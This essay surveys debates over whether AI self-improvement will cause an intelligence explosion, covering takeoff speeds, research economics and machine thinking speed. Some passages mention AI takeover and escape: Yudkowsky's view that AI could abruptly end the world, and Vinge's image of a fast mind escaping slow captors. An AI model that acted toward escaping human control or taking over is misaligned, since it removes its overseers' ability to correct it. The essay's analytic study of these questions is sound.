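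In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, remarked that a dog that thought faster would still not play chess. He also argued that intelligence at a task is different from the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. A program can recognise speech very well without being able to build a better speech recogniser. Walsh added that machine-learning systems often reach a point where further tuning no longer helps.

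Walsh's distinction is sound, but human-level machine intelligence includes the ability to do AI research, which is the skill he says is missing. His examples also come from a time when AI systems contributed little to building their successors, whereas AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

A narrower version of the objection still holds. A machine might be good at improving AI without each improvement making it much better at finding the next. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) argues that in current self-improving systems, gains in the ability to improve AI don't imply sustained acceleration, even if they are real and last a few generations. But a few generations are also too few to show that the gains will run out.

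In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. AI agents are many copies of the same trained model, and he argues that if they learn only from one another, they may converge on the same ideas. Improvement requires an outside signal of which changes are better. Developers have one for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and Salvaggio attributes much of AI's recent progress to training on such tasks. That progress doesn't mean AI has improved at the parts of research that can't be checked automatically.

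He cites an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had them design and run their own studies. The human researchers graded the results. The agents could build the software for an experiment, but they failed badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that were obviously not working.

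The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, replies that AI research resembles the mathematics at which AI already excels. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A computer can also check the results of AI research, because a new training method either produces a better model or doesn't. Each experiment brings in information from outside, which answers the comparison with a microphone. Patel's reply doesn't fully answer the NeurIPS experiment, in which the agents were weak at deciding what to test and when to give up. As long as that weakness lasts, AI will still need human researchers to improve itself, and they will limit its speed, but Salvaggio's argument doesn't show that the weakness is permanent.

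### The rising cost of progress

In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi argues that the AI industry's spending already refutes the idea of an explosion. If AI were increasingly automating its own improvement, he reasons, each advance should take less human effort and computing power. But he finds that yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

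MMLU is a poor choice of test because scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached full marks, however quickly they were improving at other things. El Louadi also wrote that every major new design of 2023–2025 came from people. Automation was not yet far advanced in that period, so this is weak evidence of what would happen once it was.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a better case, which Smith summarises. They accept that AI progress has sped up, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, and estimate that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This counts against any theory that, like Bostrom's, needs improvements to become easier. An explosion could still happen if AI lowers the cost of research labour faster than the amount needed rises. Rising costs would be a more serious obstacle if most of the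 extra money had to go on chips, because having more artificial researchers would not remove that expense.

### Naam's estimate

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that AI's current self-improvement loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away".

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out a threshold of this kind. Better algorithms affect the search for further algorithms directly, and they also raise AI's capabilities, which speed up research. Economists measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

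direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.4%. The total is 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5, which is below 1. AI helps to improve itself in this case, but progress will not keep accelerating without more people or chips.

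According to Smith, Naam thinks the loop is weak because AI can automate only short stretches of research, successive improvements in AI add less and less speed, keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute, and progress shows no sign of accelerating. In November, Naam added a comparison of three curves in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. All three track the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

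The first curve extends the results of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, by using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many tests. It gives the leading models on September 1 a time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal work and 177 times Google's, which makes the internal figures about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compares the same models at an 80% success rate, the test-based estimates are still 33 and 41 times too high. The second curve comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast of an intelligence explosion, and overshoots the companies' figures by factors of 111 and 114. The third curve, the internal data, rose much more slowly than the other two between June and October.

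One objection is that the shape of such curves depends on the choice of axes. If an index rises by ten points a year while the time horizon doubles each year, from one hour to two, four and eight, progress is steady on the index, but each year adds more hours than the last, even though both measures describe the same machines. Naam reports receiving the criticism that ECI may not be the ideal measure, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the automation of AI research.

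The objection weakens any claim that a straight line on one chart proves there is no acceleration, but it doesn't explain the gap between 26.7 hours and 12 minutes, because both figures use the same unit. That gap is good evidence that tests with clear right answers exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work.

The estimate of the loop's strength is less secure. It covers a period when people still do much of the research, and the loop should get stronger as AI takes over more of it. The claim that progress isn't accelerating is also in dispute, since METR reported in November that progress at Anthropic had sped up and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Naam says he could be wrong and everyone needs better data. His figures make an explosion in the next few months look unlikely, but we can't infer from them how strong the loop would be with no people in it. Even without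 an explosion, he expects AI to advance very fast by the standards of nearly any other technology.

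## The case for fast progress without a singularity

Naam is one of many people who expect AI to advance very fast without an intelligence explosion. Some of them think AI research will accelerate enormously, but they doubt that one machine or team will suddenly pull away from everyone else. They disagree with Good partly about speed and partly about where the improvement happens.

### Hanson's tool company

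In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued on a blog about whether an AI system could improve itself quickly enough to take over the world. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), where "foom" refers to the sudden growth they were debating.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff use its tools to make better tools. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements secret and repeat this process until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He said that tools do improve one another, but that a burst of mutual improvement usually runs out quickly. He counted at most three such bursts in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

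Hanson also gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for improving tools and assembled a team to act on the idea. In 1968 the team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped them much. Good tools need "thousands of small insights", he argued, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

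A team can get far ahead if an AI system's ability depends on a few decisive ideas that the team has. But if it depends on thousands of small ideas, no single team will have most of them, and rivals can copy those that leak out. A team that makes up 1% of its field and shares nothing would have to be about a hundred times as productive per person as its rivals to keep up.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He said a loop's strength depends on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and how much each success helps with the next. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers a little but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI system could redesign itself. Hanson answered that he didn't see why AI systems should gain a bigger advantage than human teams with good tools.

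Hanson has been more accurate about the origins of AI. Large companies built today's systems, drawing on a huge published literature and relying on text written by millions of people. His argument is weaker when applied to future progress. If Chan and colleagues are roughly right that one company could run millions of artificial researchers, that company would have its own large research community, and the hundredfold handicap would no longer look impossible to overcome.

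### Christiano's test

In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) defined a takeoff as gradual, rather than sudden, if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling in four years would take growth of about 19% a year.

Christiano expected a gradual transition because people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the best one. A slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent machine would still be very valuable, and it would already speed up research, including research on AI. By the time the best machine arrived, the world would have been changing rapidly for years.

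People call this "slow takeoff", which is misleading. If output doubled in four years, then in two, then in one, it would be eight times as large after seven years, a gain that takes about 70 years at today's rate. If the doubling times kept halving, output would become infinite after eight years, so growth can pass Christiano's test and still reach a mathematical singularity. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries. Christiano's version, with a gap of years, would count as moderate on that scale. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, gives about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs and AI that can do all of them. It compares such progress to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

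The historical record favours Christiano. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and another that was likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. Even the Industrial Revolution was gradual by this standard. However, estimates of output in prehistory are very rough, and people did the thinking in all these economies.

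In a discussion published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky said he expected the economy to grow at about 5% a year until AI abruptly ended the world. He accepted that a weaker machine would come first but thought it would have much less effect. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor an hour before it sustained a chain reaction, when it almost could but was useless as a source of power. He also estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

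Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that AI's usefulness should rise more smoothly, because engineers try to make AI useful, whereas evolution never selected apes for usefulness. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because the step from ape to human shows that a fairly small change in design can open up a wide range of abilities at once, whatever the design process selects for.

Commercial AI has so far looked more like Christiano's picture. Each generation of language models has been useful enough to help pay for the next, and none has been the equivalent of the chimpanzee, a precursor with little practical use. Defenders of sudden takeoff can reply that the decisive design has not been discovered yet. *Foom and Doom 1* makes this argument, but concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier, and lists wheels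 on suitcases among the exceptions.

Yudkowsky's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day is of little use if the remaining delay is bureaucratic. Christiano's test measures the whole economy, so it depends on how quickly people put AI to use as well as on how quickly AI improves. Suppose AI improved smoothly for ten years while regulation and habit kept world growth at 3%, and then became able to overcome those barriers. The test would record a sudden takeoff even though the technology had never made a sudden jump.

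### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether AI self-improvement requires a unified agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to treating advanced AI as a single rational agent with its own goals, because theorists first developed that model as an idealised picture of human decision makers.

His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), outline the alternative. AI systems perform tasks, and the research and development that produces new AI systems consists of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it and the technology improves recursively. The result is a growing collection of services that together can do any job, including developing new services. The collection as a whole has general intelligence, though no single system in it has to be general.

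Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* gives examples from the history of machine learning. Researchers used to work out by hand, for each new family of models, the formulas that tell a program how to adjust the weights. Software such as Theano automated this specialised work and opened it to many more people. Better methods for choosing training settings have often cut the number of trial runs to a tenth or less of what a simple search would need. None of these tools improved itself, but each made the next piece of research easier, sometimes for people working on a different problem.

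Current work on self-improving agents is similarly spread across several parts of the system. *What Improves, Who Drives It* distinguishes changes to a model's weights from changes to its "harness" (the workflows, memory and tools around it) and to the tasks it practises on. An agent can improve through any of these, and the part that proposes the changes may stay the same.

Four years after his report, Drexler wrote in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that his abstract model still fitted quite well, although large language models were far from anything he had anticipated. One general model now does many jobs that a reader of his report might have expected separate systems to do. A company can still arrange copies of that model as services with narrow tasks and limited powers, so his account still works as a way of organising AI, though it looks weaker as a forecast of what the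 parts would be like.

Drexler's account sets no limit on the speed of progress. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described a technology base "being advanced at AI speed", and in a later essay he expects research tasks to be fully automated eventually. He adds that removing one bottleneck brings a small gain, while removing all of them would bring a revolution, which is close to what Chan and colleagues say about automating the last part of the work. If Drexler is right, people could face an intelligence explosion without ever facing a single machine that has remade itself.

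### An explosion among many minds

In their *Science* article *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) set out evidence for the kind of social explosion that two of them also predict in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. They call the idea of one vast mind pulling itself up to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". In their view, intelligence has always come from the interaction of different perspectives.

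Part of their evidence comes from reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. In an earlier study of two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, Evans and co-authors found that these steps often resembled a debate between people with distinct points of view who question and correct one another. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the results indicated that it helped cause the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Developers had not trained the models to debate, and training that rewarded only correct answers was enough to increase the behaviour.

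The other part is historical. Primate intelligence rose with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy then let institutions do what none of their members could do alone. A Sumerian scribe could keep the grain accounts without understanding the economy that depended on them. Evans and colleagues expect the next step to involve eight billion people and hundreds of billions of AI agents. An agent could divide a hard problem among copies of itself and combine their results. They conclude that people should put as much work into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves, with some AI systems auditing others.

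The experiment is good evidence that argument helps a model to reason, but much weaker evidence about how fast a society of agents would improve. The history could even suggest a sharper explosion, since human societies had to raise and teach every new member, while a company can copy a trained agent. Chan and colleagues' automated workforce is also a society, so progress could come from many agents and still be explosive.

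Whether people would stay in that society matters more. Evans and colleagues say they would, in many different combinations with AI. But if the humans were the slowest part of a research team, a company in a hurry would have a reason to leave them out, and the article contains no argument that mixed teams would keep winning.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest change of anyone in this group. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. In a talk of the same name based on the essay, Narayanan said AI's transformative effects would unfold "over decades."

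"AI as Normal Technology" divides the development and spread of AI into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and finally organisations and laws change to suit the products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and a better model removes few of the limits on the later stages. Similarly, electricity brought factories large gains only after owners had redesigned the buildings and the work around electric motors.

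Reasoning models are a small example of slow adoption. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of people on the free version of ChatGPT and fewer than 7% of paying users used them on a given day. Usage rose sharply when OpenAI made the choice of model automatic, which shows how much the inconvenience of choosing had limited use. One product update lowered that barrier, whereas air traffic control, another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, still uses equipment from the middle of the twentieth century despite the obvious drawbacks.

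*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system and a better technical design cannot remove them. A footnote adds that the paper's whole thesis might be wrong, and is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that grew out of the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accepted by May 2026 that evidence was mounting that agents could work alone on certain tasks for very long periods. Their example was Google's announcement that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They pointed out that the "single prompt" behind it ran to many thousands of lines, and that Google had not released the code, so outsiders could not check how much of it the agents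 had copied.

The journalist Derek Thompson finds Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the economy persuasive. Radiologists once seemed likely to lose their work to AI, but their employment and wages were still rising in 2026. Thompson is much more worried about misuse, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of the point, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change their habits. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects may not stay gradual just because they start that way.

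Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption is strong for hospitals, courts and most offices. It is weakest for AI companies, where the people who build a tool are also its first users and can adopt it the same day. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so adoption there has taken a few years at most. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore doesn't rule out an explosion in software. To rule one out, they need the other half of their claim, that obstacles outside the system also limit how fast anyone can build better AI.

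### What would tell the views apart

Most of this group agree with the people who predict an explosion that AI will speed up AI research. They also agree with Chollet that intelligence depends on its surroundings and that no machine will improve for long in isolation. Many observations therefore fit all three positions.

Ordinary economic growth in 2026 is consistent with several views. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted it, and Thorstad would expect it too, as would Yudkowsky, who thought growth would stay on trend until the world ended. Christiano's view would be harder to defend if companies automated nearly all of their research and world output still grew at 3% a year.

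The pace of AI research is more informative, though it is easy to misread. Suppose that AI does its share of the work almost instantly and that this share rises from zero by ten percentage points a year. Research is then twice as fast after five years and ten times as fast after nine, so most of the acceleration comes late even though automation rises steadily. A report of steady progress from a company that still relies on its researchers, such as Google DeepMind's in October 2026, is therefore compatible with a gradual speed-up, a later explosion, or neither. The views imply different paces once people do very little of the work. Sceptics expect the pace to settle near its old level as problems get harder. On Christiano's view, it should already have risen a good deal before then, while on Yudkowsky's, most of the rise could still be to come.

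According to AI Impacts, Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw examples of large, "lumpy" innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance. The gap between competitors would also test his view. If one company's artificial researchers did ten years of work in one year, and rivals with similar chips and the same published papers fell years behind, Hanson would have lost his argument with Yudkowsky. If the rivals stayed a few months behind, he would have won it, even if the whole field were moving ten times as fast as it does today.

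## Would such machines think faster than people?

When people argue about an intelligence explosion, they often switch between three meanings of "speed". The first is how fast a single line of thought runs, where each step depends on the one before. The second is how many copies work at the same time. The third is how much clock time a piece of work takes from start to finish. A company's artificial researchers might do ten years of work in one year because each of them thought faster, because there were more of them, or because their projects spent less time waiting.

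Extra copies save clock time only when they can divide the work. A thousand programmers can check a thousand files in the time one needs to check a single file, but they can't finish a long proof a thousand times sooner if every step depends on the previous one. The clock time of a joint effort also doesn't show how fast any one agent thought. For example, the 88 hours in which AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 2026 were the length of the whole effort.

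The time horizon adds to the confusion because it is given in hours but doesn't measure a model's speed. METR (2026) notes in a review of such measures that the hours are how long a person takes to do a task, not how long the model takes. A model with a time horizon of 26.7 hours might need twenty minutes or a week to finish a task that takes a person that long.

### Neurons and transistors

People usually expect machine minds to be fast because computer hardware is physically faster than the brain. Bostrom compares the two in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can exchange them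 optically at the speed of light, 2.5 million times as fast.

The brain makes up for its slow parts by using nearly 100 billion of them at once. But it can't do much more than a hundred sequential steps in under a second, and Bostrom notes that many important algorithms are hard to split into parts that run at the same time. A machine that combined the brain's parallel processing with fast sequential steps could do some kinds of thinking far more efficiently. It could also be much bigger. If any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a biological brain can't be more than about 0.6 metres across, while an electronic one could be the size of a dwarf planet.

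Whether a machine would think faster than a person depends on how fast its hardware runs and on how many operations a thought takes, especially how many have to happen one after another. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supposes that it might take a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural operation. If transistors switch a billion times a second and neurons fire a hundred times a second, the machine would still be ten thousand times faster. But nobody knows how many transistor operations a human-level machine would actually need.

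The calculation behind each token, or fragment of a word, can use up nearly all of the ten-millionfold speed advantage that chips have over neurons. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 75 tokens a second. In the time it takes to produce one token, a two-gigahertz chip goes through about 27 million cycles, and a neuron could fire two or three times. A token isn't a unit of thought, so this doesn't settle whether the model or the brain is faster.

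### Paying for speed

Bostrom uses the term speed superintelligence for a mind that can do whatever a human mind can, only much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular brain that is accurate enough to think as the original did. In his illustrations, quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

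The physical world would seem almost motionless to such a mind. Bostrom imagines a mind running at ten thousand times human speed, watching a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours, though a half-second fall would actually seem to last about 80 minutes. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide from the same online reading group as *Superintelligence 6*, says the mind could cope by being very small or by living in a virtual world. Neither would help if it had to wait for a real experiment.

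Hanson asked how much speed anyone would pay for. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argued that doubling an emulation's speed should roughly double its hardware cost, up to perhaps a million times human speed. Beyond that, each further gain would cost more than the last, until no amount of money could buy more speed. Very slow emulations would also be poor value because, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, a mind running at half the speed needs half the computing power but about the same amount of memory.

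If Hanson is right about costs, the same compute could run a thousand emulations at human speed or one at a thousand times human speed, and the single fast emulation would need less memory. Hanson thought the fast emulation would be worth having when the parts of a job depend closely on one another. He suggested that one very fast emulation might write an entire large, intricate piece of software, because a team would have to keep stopping to talk. Speed would also be attractive in a race with a competitor.

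Other considerations favour slower minds. Emulations that often talk to people would run at close to human speed, and those that talk to one another would want to run at the same speed. Communicating over long distances would also be harder for fast minds, because a delay of a tenth of a second would feel like 100 seconds to a mind running at a thousand times human speed. Hanson therefore expected speeds to cluster around a few common standards.

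In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations, Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive when other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. Language models have made that order of events look unlikely. But companies now sell these models at different speeds, so his rule can be compared with real prices.

The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had begun offering a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, or $150 per million tokens of output instead of $25. Anthropic later charged $50 for the fast version of Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's documentation, the fast mode runs the same model with no change in intelligence. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* offers up to twice the speed for twice the price, which is the ratio Hanson expected for emulations. These fast modes are small, commercial versions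 of what Bostrom had in mind, with a speedup of two or three times instead of ten thousand.

### How fast current models are

Different chips can bring much larger gains. Most chips that run language models are graphics processors (GPUs). VentureBeat (2026) reports that the chipmaker Cerebras ran the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on its own hardware at 981 tokens a second, 23 times as fast as the median provider. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes a service on Cerebras chips that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed.

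Chan and colleagues equated one researcher's working day with half a million tokens when they estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. At 75 tokens a second, a model writes that much in an hour and 51 minutes, about four times as fast as a person working an eight-hour day. At 750 tokens a second, it takes 11 minutes, which is more than forty times as fast. Because a model can also work all night, it could do about 13 days of research in 24 hours at the slower rate and about 130 at the faster one.

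On these figures, the 20 million researchers would be about 1.5 million copies of a model running at 75 tokens a second, each doing the work of 13 people. The total work is the same, but fewer workers would have to coordinate, and each could follow a line of thought further in a week than a person could.

The half-million figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If a day's research needs five million tokens, the standard model takes more than 18 hours, which is slower than a person. The calculation also leaves out any time the model spends waiting for programs to run. So the evidence is compatible with anything from a model somewhat slower than a person to one several hundred times as fast, depending on the task and the chips, and even the fastest of these is far below Bostrom's figure of ten thousand.

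A model that writes quickly may still take a long time to finish a task. In late November 2026, the highest-scoring entry on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* took 41.5 minutes per task, while an entry that scored three points lower took 14.1. OpenAI reports that in a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and got better results. It also says Astra can do many time-consuming everyday tasks "faster than you can", but the measured times compare models with each other, not with people.

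For research, the most useful comparison is whether the machine can do the work at all. Chan and colleagues report that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours or days, while in 2023 they could complete only tasks that take people seconds. But GPT-6 fails at some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers solve in hours or days, so people are faster on those problems however quickly the model writes.

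### A dog that thinks faster

Vinge recognized in 1993 that speed might count for little without ability. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours running at a higher speed, and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is more than a faster version of ours. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. Walsh developed this into an argument against a singularity in a 2016 paper. He points out that human intelligence depends on many years of experience and training, and that it isn't clear greater speed can replace them. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote that processing power is "not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems".

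Walsh is right that faster chips don't amount to smarter machines, but his example fails as an objection to the explosion argument, because that argument starts with a human-level machine. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) remarks that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the example. An emulation of a good mathematician can already do mathematics, so running it faster yields more mathematics. A rival who does a year's thinking in a day has an advantage even if none of those thoughts is beyond an ordinary expert.

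Vinge didn't dismiss weak superhumanity either. He asked readers to imagine a prisoner locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Each week for the masters would give the prisoner about 19,000 years to plan an escape, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would get out. He also thought a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

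A year of thought is worth much more than a day only if the thinker keeps making progress. Researchers can test this by giving people and AI agents the same problem and comparing their results as the time limit increases. RE-Bench (2024), an early test of this kind, gave AI research problems to AI agents and human experts. The agents did better than the experts when time was short but worse when it was long. Agents of that period found the obvious improvements quickly and then ran out of ideas, so running them faster would mostly have made them get stuck sooner.

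The pattern still held in July 2026, according to METR (2026), though the agents had improved. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to cut the time needed to train a small language model. People had already cut it to about 85 seconds. Interviews with two prolific contributors suggested that another 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then gave AI agents the same problem in six long runs and looked for the budget at which people would have made as much progress as the agents.

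The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Even so, after runs costing more than $10,000, METR put the crossover for the six runs, the level of spending above which a person was better value, between zero and $3,000. The top of that range would pay for about 20 hours of a person's time.

An agent that beats a person on the first $1,000 of spending won't necessarily do so on the next $1,000. METR explains why with a model of apple-picking. If an agent can find only some kinds of improvement, it soon uses those up, and when run again it searches for the same ones. The same would be true of an agent that thought ten times as fast.

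So Walsh's dog is a fair comparison for the agents METR tested. Better models got further, and more running time didn't help the weaker ones much. METR's review of measures also finds some reason to think that new models typically reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any cost. But the comparison won't hold indefinitely. METR expects that agents will eventually stop falling behind people at large budgets, and by many definitions AI research would then be automated. The results don't cover the stronger models released since July. A machine that met the definition of human level would have to keep up with people on long projects as well as short ones, and extra speed would then be very valuable.

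### Waiting for results

Even a very fast human-level mind would have to wait for things to happen in the outside world. *Superintelligence 6* mentions the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought can't speed up progress very much, because slower processes soon hold it back.

Suppose that one cycle of research takes ten days. Researchers spend seven of them thinking, which includes planning, writing code and interpreting results, and three waiting for an experiment to run. If they think 100 times faster, the seven days shrink to less than two hours, but the experiment still takes three days:

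10 days ÷ (7/100 + 3) days = 10 ÷ 3.07 ≈ 3.3

The cycle is only about 3.3 times as fast, and even infinitely fast thought would barely improve on that. Thinking ten times faster already provides most of the gain, making the cycle 2.7 times as fast. If speed costs what Hanson supposed, going from ten times to a hundred would multiply the price of the hardware by ten and shorten the cycle by only about a sixth. A company would probably gain more by running several projects in parallel, provided it had the chips for the extra experiments.

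OpenAI's researchers commonly start a batch of experiments in the evening and look at the results in the morning. With its faster service, in which the model writes up to 14 times as fast, OpenAI expects them to complete several rounds in a working day. This is consistent with the example, in which a fourteenfold gain in thinking speed would allow nearly three cycles in the time of one.

The split between thinking and waiting varies by field and can change. Pure mathematics involves little waiting, so a mind that thought 100 times faster might get close to the full hundredfold gain. In AI research, experiments and training runs take up much more of the time. A fast mind could use the wait to design better experiments or to work out some results without running them. If that halved the number of cycles needed for a discovery, research in the example would go about 6.5 times as fast instead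 of 3.3. How far thought can replace experiments depends on how well the machine can predict their results.

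## Do better machines outpace the growing difficulty of research?

Thorstad is right that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, but this prevents an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than the supply of research labour.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that research effort was rising in several fields while the output of each researcher fell sharply. The paper is the source of Thorstad's figure that doubling chip density on schedule now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chan and colleagues note that crop science and drug development have also needed much more labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

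The eighteenfold rise in researchers doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because chips also improved enormously in that time. If chip density doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, it doubled about 21 times, while the number of researchers doubled only about four times. If each doubling in density had also doubled the number of chip researchers, there would soon have been far more of them than needed. Better chips didn't add researchers in this way because people still had to do the design work, whereas human-level AI could do its own research.

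### When labour outruns difficulty

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought illustrate this question with an imaginary laboratory that has a fixed stock of chips. It starts with one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second. Each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the workforce keeps doubling.

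If the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. If the number exactly doubles each time, the pace stays constant, and this is the dividing line between speeding up and slowing down.

Economists describe this race with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work on economic growth in 1995. Chan and colleagues write it for AI as follows, where ^ means "to the power of":

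d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of AI software, *E* is the amount of research labour, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which the software improves.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is no more than 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%.

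The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team's percentage gains halve each time the software doubles in quality.

To keep up a steady percentage pace, the workforce has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) for every doubling of *A*. A company has to hire human researchers to get that growth, but when AI does all the research, the growth comes from better software. Ord explains that the amount of AI labour is the available compute multiplied by the software's efficiency, *A*, so if compute is fixed, each doubling of *A* doubles the labour. If steady progress requires less than twice the labour, the surplus makes research accelerate.

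This happens when λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or *r*, and the threshold is 1. Above it, fully automated research accelerates. At exactly 1 it continues at a constant percentage rate, and below 1 it slows down. The same result follows from replacing *E* in the equation with a multiple of *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

The power in this version, 1 + λ − β, is the growth exponent, *p*. It is above 1 whenever *r* is.

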